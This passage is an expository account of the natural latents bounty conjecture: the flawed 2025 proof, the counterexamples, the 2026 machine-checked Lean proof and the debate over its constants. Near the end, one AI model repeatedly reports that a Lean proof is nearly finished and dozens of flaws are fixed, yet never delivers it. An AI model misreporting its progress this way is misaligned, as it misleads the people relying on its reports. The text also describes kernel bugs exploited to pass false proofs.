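| A AND B | 0.007 | 0.236 | 2.6 |

The commenter had checked seven candidates, not including A AND B, and all had ratios above 5. Another reader found a false step in the first version of the comment, but the ratios still held after the correction. A later comment pointed out that A AND B brings the ratio down to about 2.5, within the range that Wentworth and Lorell would accept. The same comment reported that a random search easily found other distributions where neither A AND B nor A OR B brought the ratio below 5. Nobody proved that those distributions had no better latent, so they did not count as counterexamples.

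The ratio also depends on how the errors are combined. The offer required each error to be small, so the largest one counts. If we add up the three errors instead, Y totals 0.27 bits under the stochastic definition and copying A totals 0.47 bits under the deterministic one, a ratio of only 1.7.

Even so, the example counted against the attempts that divided Λ into regions. Y is already a single bit, so it has no spare digits to remove, and merging its two values gives the constant latent, which has the worst ratio in the table. If the conjecture was true for this example, it had to be for a reason other than dividing Λ into regions.

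### Criticism of Wentworth's results on abstraction

The bounty was part of a research programme whose mathematics had already drawn criticism. In *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research* (2023), Nate Soares of MIRI shared the hope that humans and very capable AI systems would form many of the same concepts, and he liked Wentworth's intuitions. But on close inspection, he found the technical results "oversold and underwhelming".

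Soares criticized the telephone theorem, which says that as variables get further from a system, the only information about it that they retain is about conserved quantities. He found that Wentworth's version needs infinitely many variables, and that its claim about the infinite case is not the limit of anything true of finite ones. There are only finitely many windows, so the theorem cannot explain why different minds would share the concept of a window. Another theorem described the mathematical form that distributions take when a small summary captures everything relevant in the data. Soares objected that it assumes such a summary exists, which was what needed explaining.

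In *Natural Abstractions*, Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan wrote out formal proofs of several of the results and criticized the programme's progress and methods. Wentworth largely agreed with their criticism that some key claims lacked theoretical support, and admitted having been overexcited about one of them. In reply to Soares, Wentworth conceded having underestimated how hard it would be to extend the results to finite approximations, but doubted that this explained all of the disagreement. Another reader defended Wentworth, who had always described the mathematics to them as an early search for reasonable definitions.

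Natural latents partly answer the complaint about infinity. When Wentworth and Lorell introduced them, they said that handling approximation had been a major missing piece. The conjecture follows the same approach by asking for an explicit error bound for two observables.

The translation theorem still requires Alice and Bob to make identical predictions, and Wentworth and Lorell found that this requirement is hard to relax. In their counterexample, Alice is almost certain that a million-bit channel works perfectly, and Bob is almost certain that its output is unrelated to its input. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. The KL divergence between their predictions is then only about 50 bits in either direction, but Alice's natural latent contains the whole million-bit message and Bob's contains nothing. Some readers thought the latents should differ this much, because the two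 agents believe they live in very different worlds. If they are right, the problem is using KL divergence to decide whether two agents roughly agree.

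## The 2025 proof that closed the bounty and the flaw found in it

On 22 August 2025, four months after making the offer, Wentworth and Lorell posted their own proof of the conjecture and closed the bounty. They had spent most of those months on the problem. In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, they argued that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists with errors of at most ε, a deterministic one exists with errors of at most 9ε. About eight weeks later, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that a lemma the proof depends on is false.

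### How the proof was meant to work

The proof changes the latent three times:

1. Replace Λ with Λ′, a new value drawn at random from the distribution of Λ given X₂ alone.
2. Move from Λ′ to a Pareto-optimal latent. A latent is Pareto-optimal if no other latent has a lower error on one of the three conditions without a higher error on another.
3. Merge any values of this latent that can occur with the same value of X₂.

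Resampling reduces one redundancy error to zero, because Λ′ is drawn without using X₁, so X₁ adds no information about Λ′ once X₂ is known. The lemma was supposed to guarantee that the other redundancy error, I(Λ′;X₂|X₁), rises to at most 9ε.

The same lemma also applied to mediation, because the stochastic conditions are symmetric in X₁, X₂ and Λ, with each requiring one of the three variables to mediate between the other two. Drawing a new X₁ given X₂ produces the same joint distribution as drawing a new Λ given X₂, since both make X₁ and the latent independent given X₂. With X₁ in the role of the latent, the lemma therefore limits the mediation error to 9ε as well.

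Some Pareto-optimal latent does at least as well as Λ′ on all three conditions. At such an optimum, no small change to the latent's probabilities can improve a weighted sum of the errors, which gives an equation for every combination of values. Wentworth and Lorell compared the equations for two latent values that can both occur with the same X₂. When one redundancy error is zero, subtracting one equation from the other leaves a term that depends only on X₁ plus a term that depends only on X₂. These terms can cancel everywhere only if both are constant, so both latent values predict exactly the same distribution for X₁.

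Merging the two values then doesn't increase any of the errors. Once all such values have been merged, X₂ determines the latent. H(Λ|X₁,X₂) is therefore zero, so H(Λ|X₁) equals I(Λ;X₂|X₁), which is at most 9ε. The resulting latent has a mediation error of at most 9ε and redundancy errors of at most 9ε for X₁ and zero for X₂.

The proof shows that a suitable Pareto-optimal latent exists but does not construct it. In the comments, Wentworth and Lorell said they found the argument by simplifying the equations under the assumption that one redundancy error was zero. At the time, they mistakenly believed they had already proved that this assumption lost no generality. They also warned that Pareto-optimal latents do not have the merging property in general, so the proof needs resampling.

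Even if correct, a bound of 9ε would have been weak. For the two bits that agree 90% of the time, the hidden bit has a stochastic error of 0.171 bits, so the bound would guarantee only a deterministic latent with errors of at most 1.54 bits. A constant latent has much smaller errors. The bound was also much looser than the 2ε or 3ε in the offer, so an outsider with the same proof would have been paid only at the posters' discretion. But Wentworth and Lorell had numerical evidence that they could reduce the factor of 9.

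### The resampling lemma

Wentworth and Lorell had published the lemma a day earlier in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025). The claim is intuitive. If X₁ and X₂ contain nearly the same information about Λ, then redrawing Λ from its distribution given X₂ should not change its relationship with X₁ much.

A proof has to compare several distributions in a chain, and KL divergence is awkward for this. The divergence from P to R can be far larger than the divergences from P to Q and from Q to R put together. Wentworth and Lorell therefore switched to the Hellinger distance, the ordinary straight-line distance between two distributions when the square roots of their probabilities serve as coordinates. Straight-line distances obey the triangle inequality, so one can add up the lengths of the hops:

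- from the distribution of Λ given X₂ to its distribution given both observables
- from there to its distribution given X₁
- from there to the distribution of Λ′ given X₁

When two distributions are close, KL divergence (with natural logarithms) is about twice the squared Hellinger distance, so a redundancy error of ε corresponds to a typical distance of √(ε/2). The assumptions limit the first two hops to this length, and an averaging argument does the same for the last. The whole path is at most 3√(ε/2) long, and squaring and doubling this gives 9ε.

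The factor of two comes from a second-order Taylor approximation, which keeps the leading terms of a series and drops the rest. To show that the approximation was good enough, Wentworth and Lorell introduced a variable Γ that equals Λ with probability p and otherwise takes a fixed blank value. Replacing Λ with Γ multiplies all the errors by p, so their ratios stay the same. If the lemma failed anywhere, it would also fail for arbitrarily small errors, so proving it for small errors seemed enough.

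Soon after the post appeared, Gillen commented that this scaling step "feels like magic" and that he was "kinda suspicious of it", though everything else made sense to him. Wentworth replied that the step was almost the first thing they tried when looking for ways to transform one latent into another.

### Why the approximation fails

The scaling step is correct, but it does not make the Taylor approximation valid. The approximation requires the ratio of the two distributions' probabilities to be close to 1 for each outcome. Multiplying both probabilities by p makes them small without changing their ratio.

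Suppose one distribution gives an outcome probability z and the other gives it z/100, with the rest of the probability on a second outcome. For small z, the KL divergence is about 3.6z and the approximation gives about 1.6z. The true value is therefore about 2.2 times the approximate one, whether z is a thousandth or a billionth. If the probabilities differ by a factor of a million, the ratio is about 6.4, and it grows without limit as that factor increases.

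In the comments on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, Gillen and Harwood located the error in the third-order term of the series. Wentworth first replied that the error might not be fatal, because the whole term still goes to zero. It does, but the terms the approximation keeps go to zero at the same rate. After checking the code and the algebra, Wentworth and Lorell agreed that the step was wrong.

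A flawed proof can still have a true conclusion. Gillen and Harwood also had a counterexample to the lemma itself, where resampling multiplied the larger redundancy error by more than 10. A simpler example, with two bits that are almost always 0, shows what goes wrong:

| X₁ | X₂ | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 − 2b |
| 0 | 1 | b |
| 1 | 1 | b |

Let Λ be a copy of X₁. The mediation error and the redundancy error given X₁ are then both zero. Given X₂, Λ is uncertain only when X₂ = 1, which happens with probability 2b. In that case Λ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the redundancy error given X₂ is 2b bits.

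Now redraw the latent from X₂. Whenever X₂ = 1, Λ′ is a fresh coin flip, and it can come up 1 even though X₁ = 0. Someone who sees only X₁ = 0 considers this almost impossible, with a probability of about b/2. Someone who also sees X₂ = 1 gives it probability 1/2. KL divergence charges for the logarithm of that ratio, and the new redundancy error is about

b × (½ log₂(1/b) + 0.22) bits

Dividing by the original 2b gives a ratio of about ¼ log₂(1/b) + 0.11. The ratio is 5.1 if b is one in a million and 10.1 if b is one in a trillion. It grows without bound as b shrinks, so no constant can replace the 9. The lemma excludes zero probabilities, but replacing the zeros with small enough positive numbers barely changes these figures.

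Resampling from X₁ would have caused no problem in this example. But combining the example with an independent copy in which X₁ and X₂ swap roles makes resampling from either observable fail.

The example doesn't refute the conjecture. Λ copies X₁, so it is already a deterministic natural latent with errors of at most 2b. Resampling replaced it with a bad one.

### Finding the counterexample

Gillen and Harwood were working on a project for Dovetail, an agent foundations research group. They had planned to try for the bounty, but Wentworth and Lorell published the proof just before they started. They decided to study the proof instead and look for a better constant. Gillen and Harwood estimated that they took about 20 hours to find the flaw, followed by several days of checking.

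Much of the difficulty was numerical. The counterexamples put nearly all the probability on one outcome, and ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 significant digits, so 1 − 10⁻²⁰ rounds to exactly 1. The pair had already worked through the proof and felt confident of every step when a search first turned up a violation. Gillen assumed it was a rounding error and spent a full day trying to trace it.

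Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar violations in their own searches and dismissed them for the same reason. Their published plots seemed to show a worst case of about 8ε, just under the proven bound, and they expected to lower it to 4ε.

Gillen and Harwood switched to SymPy, a Python library that can calculate to any number of digits. SymPy turned out to have a bug that occasionally lost precision without warning, and they later moved to Mathematica. With Lorell's help, they strengthened the counterexamples until the ratio was unbounded. One parameter setting used probabilities around 10⁻⁹⁰.

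There was briefly some hope that adding the mediation condition would save the lemma. The lemma assumes only the two redundancy conditions, but the proof of the conjecture starts with all three. Earlier numerical tests had also suggested that including mediation brought the constant down to about 1, measured as the ratio of the new error to the sum of the old ones. Gillen and Harwood had an example where this ratio was 3.4, and then one where it went to infinity. The two-bit example above also shows that adding mediation doesn't save the lemma, since its mediation error is zero.

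Wentworth and Lorell thanked them and posted updates as they investigated. Within a few updates, they put the probability that this was "a fundamental and fatal flaw for a pretty big chunk of our theory" above 80%. Gillen and Harwood were less pessimistic. They had spent much of a week looking for counterexamples to the conjecture, and the best deterministic error had always been within a factor of 2 of the best stochastic error.

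The bounty did not pay for finding a mistake in someone else's proof, but finding this one was probably the most useful thing an outsider did for the problem in 2025, because Wentworth and Lorell were about to build on the result.

### What they had built on it

In the proof post, Wentworth and Lorell described the theorem as the foundation for nearly all of their future work on natural latents, and they expected to "largely abandon" stochastic latents. They still had a use for stochastic latents in data analysis, since these are fairly easy to look for in a dataset. One only needs three variables that each mediate between the other two. The theorem would have implied that a nearly deterministic relationship lay behind any such triple, and they planned to compute that relationship.

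Their first project was to rewrite their paper on translation between two agents. The new version of *Natural Latents*, dated 5 September 2025, defines redundancy by the deterministic condition and does not mention the stochastic one. Wentworth and Lorell said when they introduced it on LessWrong that the proof let them write the paper they had wanted to "without sacrificing generality". They later added a note that the proof had a fatal flaw and that the problem was still open.

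The paper's theorems do not use the broken lemma. The translation theorem from the previous section depends on Wentworth and Lorell's Dangly Bit Lemma. By this lemma, if X nearly determines Y, one can attach a copy of Y to X in any diagram of dependencies, and the diagram's error grows by at most H(Y|X). The theorem's proof starts with Bob's latent B, which mediates between X₁ and X₂, and attaches a copy of Alice's latent A to each observable. The two copies are then nearly independent given B. Since both are copies of A, B must nearly determine A.

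Each attachment adds at most one redundancy error, so the bound is ε_med + 2ε_red. Every step is an exact inequality about KL divergence, with no Taylor approximation or resampling. The algebraic proof in *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* is good independent evidence that the theorem is right.

Readers found a flaw in the paper's diagram for the converse theorem, which concerns when Alice can be sure that Bob's latent determines hers. The diagram leaves out the assumption, stated correctly in the text, that Alice's latent mediates between the observables. Without it, a constant would count as a counterexample, because every latent determines a constant.

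After October 2025, it was no longer established that the paper's theorem covered every case where a stochastic natural latent exists. A researcher who found three variables that mediated between one another had to look for the deterministic relationship directly, with no guarantee of finding it.

### Changing the order, or changing the measure

The first partial repair came from the updates in the comment thread. Wentworth and Lorell proved a chaining theorem for redundancy after discussing it with a language model. Let P be the true distribution of the observables and the latent. Let Q be the distribution obtained by redrawing the latent from X₁, S the one obtained by redrawing it from X₂, and R the one obtained by redrawing it from X₁ and then again from X₂. They showed that

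D(P‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q) + D(P‖S)

The proof splits D(P‖R) into D(P‖S) + D(S‖R). Redrawing from X₂ turns P into S and Q into R. Redrawing never moves two distributions further apart, so D(S‖R) is at most D(P‖Q).

The chaining theorem is about how badly the twice-resampled distribution approximates the original. The broken lemma instead involved comparing the twice-resampled distribution with the once-resampled one. This difference matters because KL divergence weights each outcome by its probability under the first of the two distributions being compared. In the two-bit example, the combination X₁ = 0, X₂ = 1, Λ′ = 1 has probability zero under P and b/2 after resampling. It contributes nothing to the quantity in the theorem but nearly all of the error in the lemma, so the theorem, though correct, doesn't restore the proof.

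Wentworth and Lorell also tried to generalize chaining to other patterns of dependence, but Lorell found numerical counterexamples to the most general version.

Another option, which Wentworth suggested, was to drop KL divergence and compare only the predictions about the observables. He reasoned that an error should show up in what an agent expects to see. A commenter noticed that this makes the redundancy conditions trivial. Redrawing the latent doesn't change the distribution of X₁ and X₂, so every latent would have a redundancy error of zero.

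On 31 October, Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, proved a version of the lemma with a different measure of error. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with their average, M:

JS(U‖V) = ½ D(U‖M) + ½ D(V‖M)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric, and its square root obeys the triangle inequality, so one can add up hops without approximation. It also limits the effect of rare outcomes. If one distribution gives an outcome probability u and the other gives it probability zero, that outcome adds u/2 bits to the Jensen–Shannon divergence but can make the KL divergence infinite.

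Suppose the original latent has redundancy errors ε₁ and ε₂ and mediation error ε_med, all in the new measure. After resampling from X₁, one redundancy error is zero, the other is at most (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)², and the mediation error is at most (2√ε₁ + √ε_med)². If all three original errors equal ε, both bounds equal 9ε, the same constant as in the failed lemma. Lorell tested the bounds on systems of three binary variables, using random sampling and a search for violations, and found none.

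This repairs the resampling step but changes the conjecture, which Wentworth and Lorell had stated using KL divergence. Lorell was unsure whether to move the whole theory to the new measure, and wanted a better reason for choosing an error function than that it made a proof work. One commenter argued that KL divergence has a definite meaning, which is how much is lost by modelling a true distribution with a false one, and that anyone who wishes it were symmetric is probably using the wrong tool. Another replied that this loss is what should matter to a mind that compresses and predicts its environment.

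Switching would also have a mathematical drawback. According to the discussion of the September paper, the main property of KL divergence that Wentworth and Lorell's proofs need is that errors add up across independent variables. Jensen–Shannon divergence lacks this property. A thousand independent copies of a system have a thousand times the KL error of one copy, but their Jensen–Shannon error can never exceed 1 bit.

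### The smallest cases

Gillen and Harwood kept KL divergence and went back to the original conjecture. In January 2026 they published a study of the smallest possible case, with two binary observables and a binary latent. For each distribution of the observables, they searched numerically for the stochastic latent and the deterministic latent with the smallest sum of the three errors.

The bits that agree 90% of the time are one of these distributions. The table compares the constant and copy latents with the best stochastic latent of the kind that Gillen and Harwood found:

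| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.531 | 0 and 0 | 0.531 |
| Copy of one bit | 0 | 0 and 0.469 | 0.469 |
| Best stochastic latent | 0.065 | 0.102 and 0.102 | 0.269 |

The stochastic latent is a noisy summary of the pair of bits. When the bits agree, it takes their common value about 96% of the time. When they disagree, it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The best deterministic latent is the copy, and its total is 1.75 times that of the stochastic latent.

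The copy and the constant latent tie when the bits agree about 89% of the time, each with a total error of half a bit. The deterministic latents also do worst relative to the best stochastic latent at this point, with an error ratio of 1.82. When the bits agree less than about three quarters of the time, the best stochastic latent is itself constant, so the ratio is 1.

Changing how often each bit is 1 did not seem to produce a worse ratio. For observables with three values each, Gillen and Harwood ran an automated search over distributions, and for each distribution a second search looked for the best latents. The largest ratios clustered around 1.79. A few were higher, but in those cases the inner search had got stuck on a poor latent. This problem gets worse quickly as the number of values grows, so the evidence for larger systems is much weaker.

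The 1.82 ratio also looks better than it is because it compares total errors. If each stochastic error is at most ε, their total is at most 3ε, so the ratio guarantees only that each deterministic error is at most about 5.5ε.

Gillen and Harwood came close to a full proof for the case where each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. They held fixed the parts of the latent that never varied in their numerical results, which left one unknown, and used Mathematica to solve for it as a root of a sixth-degree polynomial. They checked that no small change to the resulting latent lowers its total error, but did not rule out that a very different latent does better.

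Gillen and Harwood's attempts at a general proof failed. One used the fact that many stochastic latents are random mixtures of deterministic ones. KL divergence is convex, so the redundancy error of a mixture is at most the average of the errors of its parts. They needed an inequality in the other direction, to show that a mixture can't be much better than the best of its parts. The reverse inequalities they found in the literature had constants that grew without limit in some cases.

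They also tried to prove that every stochastic latent's error is at least some fixed fraction of the smallest error among the constant and copy latents. This would work only for small cases, because the strings in the previous section that share half their bits are a counterexample to the general claim.

Gillen and Harwood still thought the conjecture was true and called it frustratingly simple for something so difficult to prove. They had no good leads left, but suggested that an automated theorem prover might settle it within a year or two.

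## The 2026 machine-checked proof

On 11 August 2026, seven months after Gillen and Harwood suggested that an automated proof might be possible, Lorell posted one for the conjecture on LessWrong. It is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Lorell had spent about a month trying ways to get language models to write such proofs. Lorell provided no version in ordinary prose, considering the argument unfit for "even impolite human company". The page of the failed 2025 proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, now opens with a pointer to the new one.

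### The theorem

The theorem covers any two observables X₁ and X₂ that each take finitely many values. For every such pair there is a function Γ of (X₁, X₂) such that, for every latent Λ,

I(X₁;X₂|Γ) + H(Γ|X₁) + H(Γ|X₂) ≤ C × [ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + I(Λ;X₂|X₁) + I(Λ;X₁|X₂) ]

The left side is the sum of the three errors of Γ as a deterministic natural latent, and the bracket is the sum of the three errors of Λ as a stochastic one. The constant C doesn't depend on the distribution or on how many values the observables can take.

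Lorell described this as stronger than the original goal, but the two are close. The bounty called for a separate bound on each error. If each stochastic error is at most ε, the bracket is at most 3ε, so the theorem bounds each deterministic error by 3Cε. Conversely, a bound of kε on each deterministic error would imply the theorem with C = 3k. The theorem holds for both large and small errors, and its bound shrinks to zero with ε, as the offer required. However, Lorell's proof has C = 1771, which gives a bound of 5,313ε rather than the hoped-for 2ε or 3ε.

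### The size of the constant

Lorell didn't try to explain where the constant 1771 comes from, and expected to lower it soon. The worst ratio in numerical tests was about 1.838, close to the 1.82 that Gillen and Harwood had found for pairs of bits. Lorell hoped for a proof with a constant between 2 and 5.

One reader used Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, to lower the constant to 698. A later contribution reached 96, the lowest value posted in the discussion, and its author thought single digits were not far off. Someone also opened a prediction market on how low the constant would be by the end of September.

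Another reader doubted that 1.838 was the true limit and then posted a lower bound of 1.948, which showed that the earlier numerical searches had missed the worst case. For some distributions, the best deterministic latent has a total error about 1.948 times that of the best stochastic one, so no smaller C can work for all distributions.

Two examples show how much the constant matters. For the two bits that agree 90% of the time, the best stochastic latent has a total error of 0.269 bits. In the other, two large datasets share a million bits of information and some stochastic latent has a total error of 100 bits.

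| C | Guaranteed total error, two bits | Guaranteed total error, large datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 1771 | 476 | 177,100 |
| 698 | 188 | 69,800 |
| 96 | 26 | 9,600 |
| 1.948 (if achievable) | 0.52 | 195 |

In the two-bit example, a constant latent has a total error of 0.531 bits, so the theorem adds nothing unless C is very close to its lower limit. In the large-dataset example, a constant latent has a total error of a million bits. There, even C = 1771 guarantees a deterministic latent better than the constant one, and C = 96 guarantees one that misses less than 1% of the shared information. The theorem is informative only when the stochastic latent's error is already very small relative to the information the observables share.

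Lowering C alone cannot meet the offer's terms. Even with C = 1.948, the bound on each error would be about 5.8ε, so a bound of 2ε or 3ε would need an argument that treats the errors individually.

### More than two observables

One reader, working mainly with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, produced a Lean proof for any number of observables, with a constant that depends on that number.

A latent is weakly redundant if one can still work it out after leaving out any single observable, and strongly redundant if one can work it out from each observable alone. The two definitions coincide when there are only two observables, because leaving out one leaves only the other, but they can differ when there are more.

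Suppose a coin has a bias of either 30% or 70% heads, with equal probability, and the observables are 1,000 flips. Any 999 flips determine the bias almost with certainty, so the bias is weakly redundant. A single flip leaves 0.88 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about the bias, so the bias is far from strongly redundant.

The reader had meant to prove the result for strong redundancy, and noticed only after posting that the proof covered weak redundancy. An update added strong redundancy and all the cases in between, where one leaves out some fixed number of observables.

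### A stronger version that fails

Because the theorem adds the errors together, Γ may have a much larger mediation error than Λ as long as the total stays within the bound. One reader disliked this and proposed bounding the two kinds of error separately. Γ would have to mediate at least as well as Λ, and its redundancy errors could be at most a constant times those of Λ. Another reader, who could not follow the mathematics, posted a counterexample that Claude Opus 5 had found.

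Let X₁ and X₂ be fair bits that disagree with probability q, and let h(q) be the uncertainty about one bit that remains for somebody who has seen the other. The stochastic latent V reveals X₁ with probability λ and is otherwise blank, with an independent coin deciding which. Its errors are:

- Mediation: I(X₁;X₂|V) = (1 − λ) I(X₁;X₂). Once V reveals X₁, X₂ has nothing more to add about it. A blank V leaves the correlation as it was.
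- Redundancy given X₂: I(V;X₁|X₂) = λh(q). Someone who has seen X₂ is still uncertain about X₁ by h(q), and V removes this uncertainty a fraction λ of the time.
- Redundancy given X₁: I(V;X₂|X₁) = 0, since V contains nothing about X₂ that X₁ does not.

A constant Γ has a mediation error of I(X₁;X₂), which is slightly too large however small λ is. So Γ must divide the four possible pairs of bits into at least two groups. The pairs can be arranged in a ring, 00, 01, 11, 10, where neighbours share one bit. If Γ puts two neighbours in different groups, someone who sees only their shared bit can't tell which group the pair is in, which adds h(q)/2 to the redundancy errors. Dividing the ring into groups breaks it in at least two places, so the redundancy errors total at least h(q), which is exactly the total when Γ copies X₁.

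The cost ratio is therefore h(q) / λh(q) = 1/λ, which grows without limit as λ shrinks.

With q = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, V has a mediation error of 0.526 bits and a redundancy error of 0.0047 bits. Any deterministic latent that mediates as well has redundancy errors of at least 0.469 bits, about a hundred times V's. However, the constant latent misses the mediation requirement by only 0.005 bits. The errors add up to 0.530 bits for V and 0.531 bits for the constant latent, so this example does not contradict the theorem that Lorell proved.

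V is a copy of X₁ some of the time and a constant the rest of the time, so adjusting λ can give it any mediation error between those of the copy and the constant. Deterministic latents can't mix in this way, so they have only a few possible mediation errors. The problem disappears for this family of examples if Γ may have up to twice V's mediation error. The constant latent then qualifies whenever λ is at most 1/2, and the ratio never exceeds 2. Whether a version with such slack holds for every distribution is open, and the reader who had proposed the stronger version began working on one.

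Claude also suggested multiplying the mediation error by a weight w on both sides of the theorem. Lorell's result is the case w = 1. It immediately implies a bound for any other fixed weight, with C multiplied by w or 1/w, whichever is larger. A single constant that worked for every weight would be an improvement.

### What Lean checks, and what people still have to check

Lean's kernel, a small part of its code, checks that each step of a proof follows from the axioms, but it can't check that the theorem is the one its author had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for n ≥ 3. The version looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but would reject any attempted proof of it.

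A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous, since a valid proof of it can be mistaken for a proof of the real theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. Xena reports that in around 38 of these the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

Somebody therefore has to read the statement and every definition it uses, which can be a large job. According to Xena, the statement of a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Lorell's theorem needs little beyond finite probability distributions and entropy, and a reader who checked the definitions found them correct.

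Better evidence came from a reader who had written a Lean version of the conjecture, without using AI, before Lorell's post appeared. The reader wrote a short piece of code linking Lorell's proof to this independent statement, then ran the result through Comparator, a tool that checks a proof against a statement the user already trusts and is harder to fool than Lean's usual check. The reader no longer had to trust anything an AI model had written about what the theorem meant. Language models sometimes add assumptions that make a theorem easier to prove, as this reader had seen, and a hidden assumption would have prevented the two versions from connecting.

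The improved proof with the constant 698 had a small mismatch of this kind. When Claude Opus 5 rebuilt it from scratch, the code compiled, contained no unfinished steps and relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. But 698 appeared in an intermediate theorem, while the main theorems that other people's code would use still had 1771.

The kernel can also have bugs. On 25 July 2026, less than three weeks before Lorell's post, a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture appeared online. Both Lean's kernel and Nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted the false proof, and it took three days for someone to identify the bug (Openwall, 2026). Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, commented that "this is going to keep happening" because AI models are so good at finding such bugs.

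The release notes in Lean (2026) credit the discovery to Ramana Kumar, who had used the bug deliberately. A malicious program could exploit it to make the kernel accept any theorem, even when the user ran Comparator. Nanoda didn't have this bug, but Kumar had combined it with a separate bug in Nanoda. Lean's developers fixed the kernel on 28 July. According to the August notes in Lean, they later fixed more bugs, some of which could also get past Comparator unless the user added an external checker.

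The usual defence is to run several checkers. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in different languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to occur in the others. Kumar's demonstration weakens this argument when somebody is looking for bugs in all of them. Two formal-methods specialists have bet $256 on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-written proof will pass Comparator and then fool experienced Lean users for at least 48 hours.

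None of this gives much reason to doubt Lorell's theorem. Gillen and Harwood had already looked hard for counterexamples, and the largest reported ratio is below 2, far below 1771. A kernel bug would matter much more for a theorem that other evidence contradicted.

### Whether an unreadable proof is useful

In *We have proof automation now*, Langley (2026) argues that, in theory, once a statement is correct, only the existence of its proof matters. Langley is writing about verified software and makes exceptions for proofs that programmers must keep adapting as the code changes and for proofs so complicated that checking them exhausts a computer's memory.

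This view fits Wentworth and Lorell's main reason for wanting the theorem, which was to use deterministic latents in their paper without losing generality. For that, they only need to know that the conjecture is true. Anyone who finds a stochastic natural latent with a small enough error can now be sure that a deterministic one exists, and the paper's translation theorem applies to it. However, the current constants rule out many of the moderate errors they care about.

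Their plan to compute nearly deterministic relationships in datasets requires a practical way to find a suitable Γ, but the theorem only guarantees that one exists. Trying every possibility soon becomes infeasible. Two observables with four values each have 16 possible pairs of values, which can be divided into groups in more than ten billion ways. Lorell wrote that a constructive proof would be very welcome.

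A commenter asked why such a simple conjecture had been so hard to prove, and suggested that a theory might be missing in which the proof would be short, or that the conjecture might be unnatural. Lorell had no idea, and had not gone over the proof's internals carefully, which Lorell called both a drawback and a selling point of using Lean. Someone else argued that if the true constant is about 2, a proof that gives 500 probably relies on mechanisms that have little to do with why the theorem is true. This seems right, and it is a good reason to keep lowering the constant, even for people who will never need the exact number. Another reader promised to spend as long as necessary understanding a proof with a small constant, if one appeared.

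The proofs are partly understandable. The one that gives 698 uses the maximal correlation of X₁ and X₂, which is the highest correlation between any function of X₁ and any function of X₂. This proof at least starts from the right structure, because the maximal correlation equals 1 exactly when both observables determine the same varying quantity, as they do with the block labels in the error-free case.

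A readable proof can also mislead. The 2025 proof seemed to explain a great deal, but the explanation depended on a false lemma.

### Language models as solvers

In 2025 a commenter on the bounty gave an outline of a proof to Google's Gemini, which could not complete it. Some attempts in 2026 also failed. One reader spent about two weeks prompting Claude Fable in the background until it reported a similar theorem with a large constant. The reader didn't trust the result and asked for a Lean version. Over the next week, the model repeatedly reported that it was nearly done and had found and fixed dozens of flaws, and the reader gave up. Another reader had been giving the problem to models to use up a weekly allowance before it reset, also without success.

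Lean seems to explain why these attempts turned out differently from Lorell's. A language model can produce plausible arguments faster than anyone can read them, and a person who has to find the flaw in each one gains very little. Once the statement is written in Lean, the computer rejects the bad arguments and the models can keep trying. Automatic checking also let strangers improve the constant without Lorell having to check their proofs. It removes much of the judging that a bounty normally requires, although the poster still has to write the right statement.

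There is no public sign that anyone received money for the proof, the lower constants or the counterexample. When Wentworth and Lorell closed the bounty, they joked that they would accept the $500 themselves, and they later added "Nope, nevermind" to the notice. The eventual solver was one of the two people who had offered the bounty. The readers who improved the result seem to have done so mostly for fun, using computing time they had already paid for.

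Most work building on the theorem so far has been further mathematics about it, such as extending it to many observables and searching for the best constant. One contributor, who had spent a great many tokens but little personal time on the problem, called it a fun challenge and one of the trickier formal problems in the area. They didn't think it was particularly important to the wider research on natural abstractions, compared with much of the other work there.

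## The bounty on maximal shared information

In May 2025, about two weeks after offering $500 for the conjecture on natural latents, Wentworth and Lorell offered up to $1,000 for a stronger one. They wanted a proof that any two variables have a single latent containing nearly everything the two share. The conjecture is false as stated, although it holds when there are no errors.

### Redunds and the offer

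A redund is a latent Γ that satisfies the two stochastic redundancy conditions to within ε, whether or not it mediates between the observables. A pair of observables can have many redunds. If two documents share a headline and a date, the headline is a redund, the date is another, and the two together are a third. A maximal redund Ω contains what all the others say about the observables. For some constant C, it has to meet three conditions:

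- Ω is itself a redund, to within Cε.
- For every Γ that is a redund to within ε, I(Γ;X₁,X₂|Ω) ≤ Cε. Someone who knows Ω learns almost nothing more about the observables from Γ.
- H(Ω|X₁,X₂) ≤ Cε, so Ω is nearly a function of the observables.

Wentworth and Lorell posted *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* on 6 May 2025, promising $500 for a proof that such an Ω always exists. As with the first conjecture, a C of 2 or 3 would definitely be enough, and the bound had to hold for large ε too. They would pay another $500 if the bounds were good enough to settle the first conjecture. They might divide the money among people who posted steps that the final proof relied on, or pay part of it for a counterexample.

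The first conjecture would follow in a few lines. Suppose Λ is a stochastic natural latent to within ε. Then Λ is a redund, and

I(X₁;X₂|Ω) ≤ I(X₁;Λ|Ω) + I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Ω|X₁)

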